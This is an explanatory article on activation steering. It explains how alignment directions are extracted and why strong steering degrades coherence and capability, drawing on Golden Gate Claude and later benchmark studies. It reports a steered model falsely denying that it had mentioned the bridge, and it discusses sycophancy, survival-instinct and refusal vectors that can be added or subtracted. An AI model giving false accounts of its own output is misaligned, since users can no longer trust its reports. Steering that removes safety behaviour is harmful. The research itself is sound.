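# Why amplifying an "alignment direction" inside a language model tends to degrade its coherence and capability

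## What does it mean to dial up an "alignment direction"?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. The model's weights, the billions of parameters set during training, don't change. Researchers first find a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with some trait, such as honesty, and then push the activity along that direction as the model produces each word. If the trait is one developers want in a safe assistant, we can call the direction an alignment direction, and dialling it up means pushing harder along it. A moderate push often has roughly the intended effect, such as making the model more honest, but a strong one tends to spoil the text and weaken the model's abilities. This happened in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic pushed its chatbot towards the idea of the Golden Gate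 Bridge.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then passes the list through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta used in much of the early steering work, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the list at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the list: each computes something from it and adds the result back in. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations, and the running total is the residual stream. McCormick (2025) describes the whole process as a sum, in which the final vector is the input embedding plus everything that the layers have contributed along the way:

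final vector = embedding + (attention output + feed-forward output) of layer 1 + … + the same for the last layer

From that final vector the model computes a probability for every possible next token, one token gets chosen, and the process repeats.

Everything enters the residual stream by addition, so researchers can add a vector of their own, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution. But both parts of a layer are non-linear, so doubling the vector doesn't necessarily double its effect on the text.

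### Concepts as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent meaningful concepts as such arrows. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point near "queen". Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use only how far an activation lies along one direction, can recover things like parts of speech with high accuracy. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that a probe shows only that the information is present, whereas steering the model along a direction and seeing its output change shows that the model uses that information.

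*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, from a strong form, that all of them are, and finds much better support for the weak form. One of its counterexamples is a model trained on Othello moves, whose representation of the board looked highly non-linear. This counterexample is weaker than it sounds, because Neel Nanda argued in a 2023 reply to the Othello work that the board representation is linear after all. Steering towards honesty requires only that honesty be linear, but turning up honesty without changing anything else requires a good deal more.

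That promise looks harder to keep if a related idea, the superposition hypothesis, is right. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only almost at right angles to each other.

### Finding a direction by comparing examples

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one set of activations from another. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL, a small 2019 model, on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added a multiple of that difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because", it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Zou and colleagues followed in the same year with a broader programme named representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large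 Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how that programme finds a direction for honesty, which is to instruct the model to be honest in some prompts and to lie in others, then take the difference between the resulting activations.

A single pair of prompts is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds, and their method, CAA for short, became the standard one. (Later papers often cite the work under the name Rimsky, with the date 2024.) Their examples are multiple-choice questions. One asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The researchers write the question out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. They record the residual stream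 at that final letter, subtract, and average over all the pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two versions of one question, and N is the number of questions. The calculation gives a separate v for each layer.

With two dimensions in place of 4,096, and invented numbers, three questions about honesty might come out like this:

| Question | Honest answer, h⁺ | Dishonest answer, h⁻ | Difference |
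|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 7) | (4, 2) | (2, 5) |
| 2 | (5, 9) | (1, 6) | (4, 3) |
| 3 | (7, 5) | (4, 1) | (3, 4) |

The average difference is v = (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Suppose that on a new prompt the model produces the activation (8, −6), which has length 10 and is at right angles to v, so it contains no "honesty". Adding v once gives (11, −2). Adding it four times gives (20, 10), and the added part, (12, 16), has length 20, twice the length of the original activation.

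Averaging removes differences that vary from question to question but keeps any consistent difference between the two sides, including unwanted ones. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that the activations always separate by whether the last letter is an A or a B, so if the honest answer in a dataset was usually A, the resulting vector would partly represent the letter A.

With a decent dataset, the effect is easy to see. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B Chat about eating dessert for every meal. When they added the sycophancy vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, the model called this a great idea. When they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

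### Finding a direction with a sparse autoencoder

To find a direction by subtraction, researchers must know in advance which trait to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead extracts a large dictionary of directions from the activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each one seems to be about. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

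An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a value fᵢ(x) for every entry in the dictionary, setting negative results to zero. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those values:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and b a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ. The penalty forces the network to explain each activation with few entries. Those entries are the features.

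The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token. In every dictionary, the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the features left up to 35% unexplained. Some features are very specific. For example, one responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments.

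Features get their labels from the texts that activate them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) warns that the contexts in which a feature fires need not match its effect on the output when someone amplifies it. For example, amplifying a feature that fires on discussions of bias may increase or reduce bias.

### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

Once there is a direction, the basic operation is

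h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation the model would have had, v the direction and α the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. In CAA the researcher picks one layer and adds the same αv at every token after the user's prompt.

Clamping is different. It sets the feature to a chosen value c, whatever the value was before. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and f its current value, clamping amounts to

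h′ = h + (c − f)d

so the size of the push depends on the token. Take the toy direction again and compare two tokens. The first is (8, −6), with no component along the direction, and the second is (6, 8), with a component of 10. Adding v raises the components to 5 and 15. Clamping both to 10 moves the first token to (14, 2) and leaves the second where it was.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes CAA for ignoring how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can have quite different results on different prompts. Clamping avoids that problem, but it also forces the feature to be present on tokens where it would normally be zero. Activation capping, a later method, intervenes only when a component leaves a set range. Researchers use "steering" for all of these methods. Anthropic's 2024 steering experiments, for instance, add a constant to SAE features rather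 than clamping them.

### How strong is a given push?

The number α means very little by itself. Turner and colleagues usually searched for coefficients between 3 and 20, Panickssery and colleagues ran their multiple-choice tests at 1 and −1, and Anthropic used values from −20 to 20. We can't compare steering strength from these figures alone, because the vectors differ in length and so do the activations they modify.

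Activations differ in size even within one model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the residual stream in GPT2-XL and found that it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A vector half as long as the typical activation at layer 5 is therefore only about a tenth as long as the typical activation at layer 41. This pattern is common but not universal, and in some EleutherAI models the length falls at certain layers.

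The ratio is what counts, because each part of a layer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, with its overall size normalised away. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, accordingly defines a relative strength:

η = (length of the added vector) / (average length of an unsteered activation at that layer)

In the toy example, if 10 is the typical length, then α = 1 gives η = 0.5 and α = 4 gives η = 2. CAA vectors taken from different layers also differ in length, and Panickssery and colleagues deliberately kept those differences. This may offset some of the growth in the stream, but the amount depends on the model and the behaviour, so comparing layers or models requires measuring the lengths of both the vectors and the activations. Two pushes with the same η have the same relative size, but their effects may still differ because a network may be far more sensitive to one direction than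 to another.

### Which directions count as alignment directions?

"Alignment direction" is shorthand for several directions, and no one has established a single direction that the term refers to. It covers directions for honesty, such as the one from Zou and colleagues, and for neutrality, such as the features for impartiality and multiple perspectives that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It also covers directions for assistant-likeness, the tendency to answer as a helpful assistant rather than as some other character.

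Researchers usually treat refusal as a proxy for harmlessness. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) builds a refusal direction by subtracting activations for complying with harmful requests from activations for refusing them. This is a fairly narrow notion of harmlessness, since a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Sometimes it is more useful to subtract a direction than to add it. For example, the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues studied include sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct, which developers would mostly want to reduce. These directions may not have anything in common, even though the term "alignment direction" covers them all.

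### Why the idea appeals

Steering needs no retraining. Panickssery and colleagues estimated that making a CAA vector for a 7-billion-parameter model takes less than five minutes on one GPU, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune the same model on a thousand examples. The time saved is modest at that scale, but making the vector also takes less memory because the model only has to run forwards. Steering is also reversible, since no longer adding the vector restores the original model exactly. Wehner and colleagues note that an operator could adjust the strength for each request.

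The control is also continuous, since α can take any value. Turner and colleagues contrast this with prompting, where a given word is either in the prompt or not. Adding the vector can also increase the effect of a prompt. On multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for it, and 0.93 with both the prompt and the vector. Sycophancy in the same model barely changed, falling from 0.63 to 0.60 when the researchers added the vector meant to increase it.

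Finally, a labelled direction at least looks understandable, unlike a million small weight changes. Turner and colleagues imagined a future "Be helpful" vector that would improve safety while preserving the model's capabilities. The main practical limit they saw was that users must be able to read and change the activations, which commercial interfaces generally don't allow.

### How researchers measure the cost

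In this literature, capability means performance on tasks unrelated to the steered trait. The most common test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Others include GSM8K (school math problems) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). Researchers compare the model's scores with and without steering.

Studies that report MMLU results can measure different things. Panickssery and colleagues cut each question down to two options and reported the average probability that the model gave to the correct one. Guessing would score 0.5, and their unsteered model scored 0.63, so the score had little room to fall. Anthropic estimated accuracy by sampling ten answers per question. Raj counted right and wrong answers on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

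Text is coherent when it is well formed, relevant and consistent. Coherence has no standard test, and researchers usually have another language model grade the output against written instructions, sometimes with human readers as a check. Panickssery and colleagues used both GPT-4 and people, found that larger multipliers made the writing worse, and restricted the range of their experiments for that reason.

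Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, but perplexity has two different uses. Raj uses it to measure capability, by checking whether steering makes the model worse at predicting a fixed 32,768-token body of Wikipedia text. In their sentiment tests, Turner and colleagues use a separate, unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's output, and treat high perplexity as a sign of clumsy text. This second method can miss repetition, because a passage that keeps repeating one phrase is very easy to predict and can get an excellent score.

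## What did Golden Gate Claude show?

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put it online for about 24 hours in May 2024. The demo followed an experiment that Templeton and colleagues published earlier that week. Anthropic published the steering strength for the experiment but not for the demo.

### The clamping experiment

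Templeton and colleagues intervened at the middle layer of the model. At every token, including those in the user's prompt, they split the activation into the part that their sparse autoencoder could rebuild and the part it couldn't. They clamped one feature in the rebuilt part, added the other part back unchanged, and passed the result to the later layers.

Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times the highest value it had reached on the autoencoder's training data. The feature stayed at that value on every token, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the bridge.

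The model then began to describe itself as the bridge. *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, a chat log from the Pantsbuild software community, quotes Anthropic's example. When asked about its physical form, Claude would usually answer that it was an AI model and had none, but with the feature amplified it answered that its physical form was the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to push a feature far beyond its natural range to get interesting results. They suspected that a concept normally activates several related features together, so a single feature amplified on its own has to compensate for the missing ones. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They don't report where between 10 and 100 times the text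 starts to become incoherent.

Clamping other features in the same study produced similar errors. The researchers gave the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2 and asked for its output. The model normally answered 2, but with a feature for addition clamped to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. With a feature for code errors clamped to 3 times its maximum, it produced an error message for a program that had no error. Both outputs were well formed, and each error matched the label of the clamped feature.

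### What the public saw

Anthropic gave three examples in its announcement of the demo. The model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge.

Users soon found other examples. Willison (2024), a software developer, asked the model to name a pet pelican and reported the result in *Golden Gate Claude*. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the model described as suitable for a bird with a striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. Willison also quotes the model's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, in which the cook wipes away any fog, pours the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination" and lets it dry, after which pedestrians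 can still walk across.

The pretzel recipe is grammatical and keeps the form of a recipe, with instructions in a sensible order and a drying step at the end. But its subject changes from pretzels to a bridge. The model could still write sentences and recognise what kind of text the user wanted, but it failed to keep the content on the user's request.

A member of the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, which produced *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), gave a selection of such replies to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, and asked for a diagnosis. Opus listed constant returns to the bridge and false beliefs about itself, alongside "preserved grammar and fluency". This is a fair description of the transcripts but not a measurement, because the lab had picked the examples by hand and presented them to Opus as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient.

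The demo also distorted the model's account of itself, though not always as badly as the clamping experiment did. In *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), a transcript posted during the demo, the model answers "who are you?" by saying it is Claude, an AI made by Anthropic with no physical form. It adds that it is particularly fascinated by the Golden Gate Bridge. The demo's clamp strength is unknown. It may have been weaker than the experiment's factor of ten, but the same strength could also have produced this answer, since the questions differed and a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

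### Did the model notice?

Some transcripts contain corrections and apologies. In riceissa's transcript, they come only after the user complains. The model denied being obsessed with the bridge when the user asked why it was. It also denied that it kept mentioning the bridge, claiming that its first message hadn't mentioned it at all and had "only described views of the iconic bridge".

The user then proposed a game in which the model would give ten replies without mentioning San Francisco or the bridge. The model accepted in a reply that mentioned "the iconic San Francisco bridge". For several rounds it broke the rule, admitted this when the user pointed it out, promised to do better and broke the rule again. At one point it denied having mentioned San Francisco in its previous reply, although it had. It eventually abandoned the game and praised the view.

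Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* includes an exchange in which a user asked for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge. The model gave a few steps, then wrote that the iconic orange bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking. It started a new paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over…" and went on to claim that there was no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the Golden Gate Bridge. Here the model corrected itself without a complaint from the user, but the correction returned to the bridge.

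The publication *Transformer* wrote that Golden Gate Claude mostly seemed unaware of its own strangeness, with occasional hints of "fleeting self-awareness". Fiora Starlight recalled in a forum comment, without giving a transcript, that the model often tried to talk about other things and sometimes briefly succeeded. In *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the model didn't seem aware of its obsession until it had mentioned the bridge repeatedly.

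Anthropic's explanation needs the fewest assumptions. A language model receives its own earlier words as input, so a bridge in the middle of a pie recipe is an obvious mistake in that input, and an apology is a likely continuation. The model can produce one without any access to the clamp. Anthropic contrasts this with its later experiments on Claude Opus 4.1, in which researchers injected a concept into the activations and asked the model whether it detected anything. In about 20% of trials, the model reported the concept before writing anything about it, and the Golden Gate transcripts contain no comparable report.

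The corrections didn't last because the clamp forces the bridge feature to the same value at every token, including those after "Whoops". Later layers can counteract some of the clamp's effect, but they can't turn it off.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) measures feature activity in a steered model that corrects itself mid-answer. Features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active while the model was off topic as in ordinary answers that needed no correction, and still 2.1 times as active after it returned to the subject. The paper suggests that the steering still influences the model at that point and the model has to keep suppressing it. These figures alone don't prove that the features cause the correction, but they fit the paper's broader finding that self-correction reduces the effect of steering without eliminating it.

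### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the demo or vary its strength. The closest open reconstruction is the Eiffel Tower Llama, which uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers. Its makers took a feature at layer 15 that responds to texts about the Eiffel Tower and began by adding the feature's direction at a constant strength.

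Testing values by hand already showed that the strength one prompt needed could ruin the answer to another. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as a large metal structure, as intended, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When it was asked for ideas for starting a business, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and the tower appeared only at 11.

They then searched more systematically, running 50 instructions at each of a range of strengths. A second language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it referred to the tower, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The makers combined the three grades with a harmonic mean:

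combined score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The combined score is zero if any grade is zero. With an ordinary average, the unsteered model would have wrongly ranked above the best steered setting in the search. The unsteered model's grades of about 0, 2 and 2 average 1.33, while the best steered setting averaged about 1.08.

The search found three ranges:

| Size of the push, relative to a typical activation at layer 15 | Tower present | Instruction followed | Fluency |
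|---|---|---|---|
| Well below half | 0 | close to 2 | close to 2 |
| About half | about 0.75 | about 1.5 | about 1.0 |
| Well above half | falling again | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |

The best relative strength η was around 0.5, but the useful range was narrow. Steering below that range had no effect. As the model began to mention the Eiffel Tower, its grades for fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. Above the range, it produced strings like "E E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower at all.

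Even at the best setting, the steered model did poorly on 400 further instructions. It averaged 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and its combined score averaged 0.44. An answer with no zeros gets a combined score of at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers got a zero on one or more measures. The same model without steering, told in its system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, had an average combined score of 1.67 and a fluency of 1.55.

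Clamping the feature instead of adding a constant put the Eiffel Tower into more answers without lowering the other grades. Making sampling less random and mildly penalizing repeated tokens made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers brought only a marginal gain. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion of Templeton and colleagues that a lone feature needs an extreme value because the features that usually accompany it are missing. The eight features may have been near-duplicates of each other, and the grades were so noisy that the search may have missed a better combination.

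Claude 3 Sonnet still wrote sentences when Anthropic clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, but the Llama model broke down well before that point. The Llama model's Eiffel Tower feature had a recorded maximum of 4.77, and a typical activation at layer 15 has a length of roughly 15. Ten times the maximum would be a push about three times as long as the activation itself, and in practice almost any strength above 20 gave gibberish. A larger model may tolerate more. Or the bridge feature's maximum may be a much smaller fraction of a typical activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would make 10 times the maximum a gentler push. Anthropic hasn't published the lengths needed to check this.

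The two cases also differ in fluency. Golden Gate Claude's sentences were mostly fluent, while fluency was the lowest of the Eiffel Tower Llama's three grades, so we shouldn't assume that steering too hard normally produces fluent digression. Part of the difference may come from how the examples were selected, because the Llama was graded on a random sample of instructions, while the Claude transcripts are ones that people found worth sharing.

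### How far does the analogy with alignment go?

Golden Gate Claude's loss of relevance is poor evidence that a model with its honesty turned up would wander off the subject. The demo amplified a topic, and the intended effect of bringing the bridge into the model's answers was often what made them irrelevant, as in a pie recipe. Honesty is a way of answering, so making a pie recipe more honest wouldn't introduce an unrelated subject.

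The difference is smaller if the honesty direction is partly about a topic. A feature's label need not match its effect, so amplifying an "honesty" feature might only make the model talk about honesty more. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the safety-related features they found, since knowing about lies is different from lying. They did steer behaviour with some of these features, including ones for sycophancy and secrecy. But when they compared features with vectors made from a few examples, they chose seven cases in which steering with the feature had already worked. We therefore can't infer from the comparison how often an arbitrary behavioural feature would have the effect its label suggests.

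Another reason for caution is that the demo used a single strength, so it doesn't show how much damage a weaker push would have done. Anthropic wanted people to see the impact of its interpretability research, which required an effect that users would notice in most conversations, and Anthropic warned them in the interface not to expect "reasonable" responses. A developer who wanted a slightly more honest assistant would instead look for the weakest push that worked.

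Anthropic didn't release any capability scores for the demo. Examples such as jokes about pelicans, or recipes the model couldn't keep the bridge out of, don't show whether it got worse at tasks like arithmetic. Anthropic ran capability tests on other steered features later in 2024.

A constant push ignores context, and this does carry over to alignment directions. The clamp held the bridge feature at the same value whether the user asked about San Francisco or apple pie, and explicit requests to leave the bridge out worked for a few sentences at most. A constant push towards honesty would likewise act on a request for a short story, which isn't meant to be literally true. The demo can't show whether this would spoil the story, because that depends on the direction and the strength of the push.

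Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is accurate about its location, one feature at one layer, but the effects were much broader. The change affected the model's recipes and fiction, its description of itself and its ability to follow a simple instruction.

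## How much capability is lost as steering gets stronger, and does prompting cost less?

Weak steering often reduces capability too little for researchers to detect, while strong steering can make a model unusable. In between, reported average losses on multiple-choice tests range from under 3 to about 18 percentage points. Asking for a trait in the prompt usually does less damage than steering towards it. But prompting may also change the behaviour less, and it seems to work less well for removing a trait.

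### A safe range and then a steep fall

Anthropic published an early set of measurements in October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude. Its researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, including neutrality features. They used nine steering strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model on MMLU and PubMedQA.

Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy. Outside that range accuracy dropped sharply, and at some extreme settings the model became unusable. Results on PubMedQA were similar. The researchers were surprised that all 29 features had the same safe range. Steering within that range still changed the model's answers. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

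The shared range suggests that steering strength mattered more than which feature was steered, at least for these features. But Anthropic tested only 29 related features out of millions, and only nine strengths, so the steep fall could begin anywhere between 5 and the next strength tested. The accuracy estimates were also noisy, so the researchers could have missed a loss of a point or two inside the range. They also steered the model while it read each question as well as while it answered, so some of the lost accuracy may come from misreading the question.

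Free text shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 open models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarised chats, news stories and scientific papers. They used mean-difference vectors like those of CAA for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, with multipliers from −5 to 5, which aren't on the same scale as Anthropic's. In every model, multipliers beyond 2 in either direction made the summaries substantially worse. The summaries contained made-up facts that suited the steered trait, and at higher strengths they became repetitive.

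Here the safe range did depend on the direction. Steering Llama 8B for sentiment left its summaries about as close to the reference summaries as before, up to a multiplier of 1.5. Steering for toxicity made them much worse beyond 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the toxicity vector has to override. But the toxicity vector may simply have been longer, which would make the same multiplier a stronger push.

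### What a default setting can cost

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at its default strength. Auto Steer takes a plain-language request, such as "be funny", and generates examples that do and don't fit it. It then looks for SAE features that distinguish the two groups, calculates a value for each, and returns a short list of features to edit.

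The researchers wrote 14 requests, from "professional" to "misleading", and drew 171 questions from MMLU, three per subject. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had to reason in writing before answering. Each model answered every question without a request, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the reasoning for coherence and fit with the request.

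| Model and method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

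Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 18 points and the larger one's by about 12. The paper's headline drops are slightly larger, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, because they compare Auto Steer with prompting.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. Prompting did the least damage, but it also changed behaviour very little, raising the behaviour score by only 0.02 in the 70B model. We would expect a prompt with almost no effect to be harmless, so this comparison doesn't show whether prompting would still do less damage than steering if both raised the score by the same amount.

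Combining prompting with steering gives better evidence about whether the requested behaviour itself causes the wrong answers. In the 8B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer raised the behaviour score from 3.34 to 3.86 and accuracy by more than 6 points. If the behaviour were the cause, accuracy should have fallen. In the 70B model, accuracy also recovered but the behaviour score fell, so the prompt may just have weakened the effect of steering.

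Accuracy also varied widely between requests. With Auto Steer, the 8B model scored 60.8% when asked to be concise, 32.2% when asked to be humorous, and 24.7% when asked to be educational, which is about what it would get by guessing among four options. The model may still have known the answers to some of the questions it failed, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required format, and incoherent responses often lacked that mark.

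The study's biggest gap is that it tests only one steering strength. Weaker steering might have kept much of the behaviour with far less loss of capability. The default strength may also have been relatively stronger for the 8B model than for the 70B model, which would explain part of the difference between them.

### Setting a limit on the loss

Raj approached the problem from the other side, by fixing the acceptable loss first and then looking for the largest change in behaviour within it. The study used CAA on four models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. It covered the seven behaviours from the original CAA work, each of which Raj tried to increase and to decrease. That makes 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases. For each case, the procedure was:

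1. Make the vector from one set of questions, and use a second set to find the layer where steering changes the behaviour most.
2. At that layer, try multipliers of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the intended direction, and measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage).
3. Discard any multiplier that might exceed the budget on any of the three tests. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.
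4. Take the remaining multiplier with the largest effect on behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if nothing useful remains.
5. Freeze this setting and test it on new questions.

The rule in step 3 uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

lower end of (steered accuracy − unsteered accuracy) ≥ −budget

A frozen setting passed if it still moved the behaviour in the intended direction on new questions and all three capability tests still met this rule.

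| Budget | Cases with a setting to test | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the tightest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 met the capability rule. Across all budgets, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average, both on the questions Raj used for selection and on the new ones.

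The survival rate of 37.5% probably makes weak steering look more harmful than it is. Suppose steering changes the model's answers to 90 of 1,500 questions, 45 from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.2 points below zero, so the setting fails a 1-point budget. Raj warns that low survival at this budget may partly reflect this uncertainty. The jump from 37.5% to 72.7% therefore doesn't mean steering suddenly becomes safe once we accept a loss of 3 points.

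No model was consistently the easiest to steer safely. At the 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five settings survived and none of Llama 2's three did. At the 3-point budget, Mistral had the lowest survival rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 the highest (12 of 14). The test that limited steering was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other models, so testing only on MMLU could have missed settings that lost too much on HellaSwag.

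Raj also checked whether any disturbance of similar size would have changed the behaviour. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did random vectors rescaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did. The behavioural gain therefore comes from the vector's particular direction rather than from general disruption.

### Losses outside the protected tests

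A budget limits losses only on the tests it includes. Raj ran the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, meaning the probability the model gave to each correct token fell by roughly 6% on average. Stronger steering tended to do more damage on both tests, with a rank correlation between relative strength and loss of 0.82 for text prediction and 0.57 for mathematics.

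The GSM8K result is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Raj used only 64 questions, so a 10-point loss is six or seven questions, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The average is more reliable than any single case, but every case used the same 64 questions, so an unrepresentative selection would distort them all. Still, half the average loss would be well over 3 points.

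The benefit was also less reliable outside the two-option questions that Raj used to select settings. Raj had the models write free answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol graded from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, with an average score of 1.35 when the vector was subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when it was added. However, adding the refusal vector slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. A setting that works on multiple-choice tests can therefore make the model worse at mathematics without changing its free answers as intended.

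### Does a prompt do the same job for less?

*AxBench* (2025), the most widely used benchmark for this comparison, tests steering against prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. A language model grades each response on how well it expresses the concept, its relevance and its fluency, and the grades are combined as they were for the Eiffel Tower Llama. In the original comparison, prompting and fine-tuning beat the steering methods, and sparse autoencoders did poorly.

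Part of that poor result seems to come from choosing the wrong features. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and relabelled features using labelled examples in *Steering LLMs?*, SAE steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The example texts may also put steering at a disadvantage. *AxBench* generates them with instructions to give a response related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A vector made from such examples could pick up some incoherence along with the concept.

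The AxBench score also leaves out most kinds of capability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures eleven side effects, including changes in MMLU, mathematics, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It tests 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Its composite score averages the changes, each expressed as a fraction of that measure's full range, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

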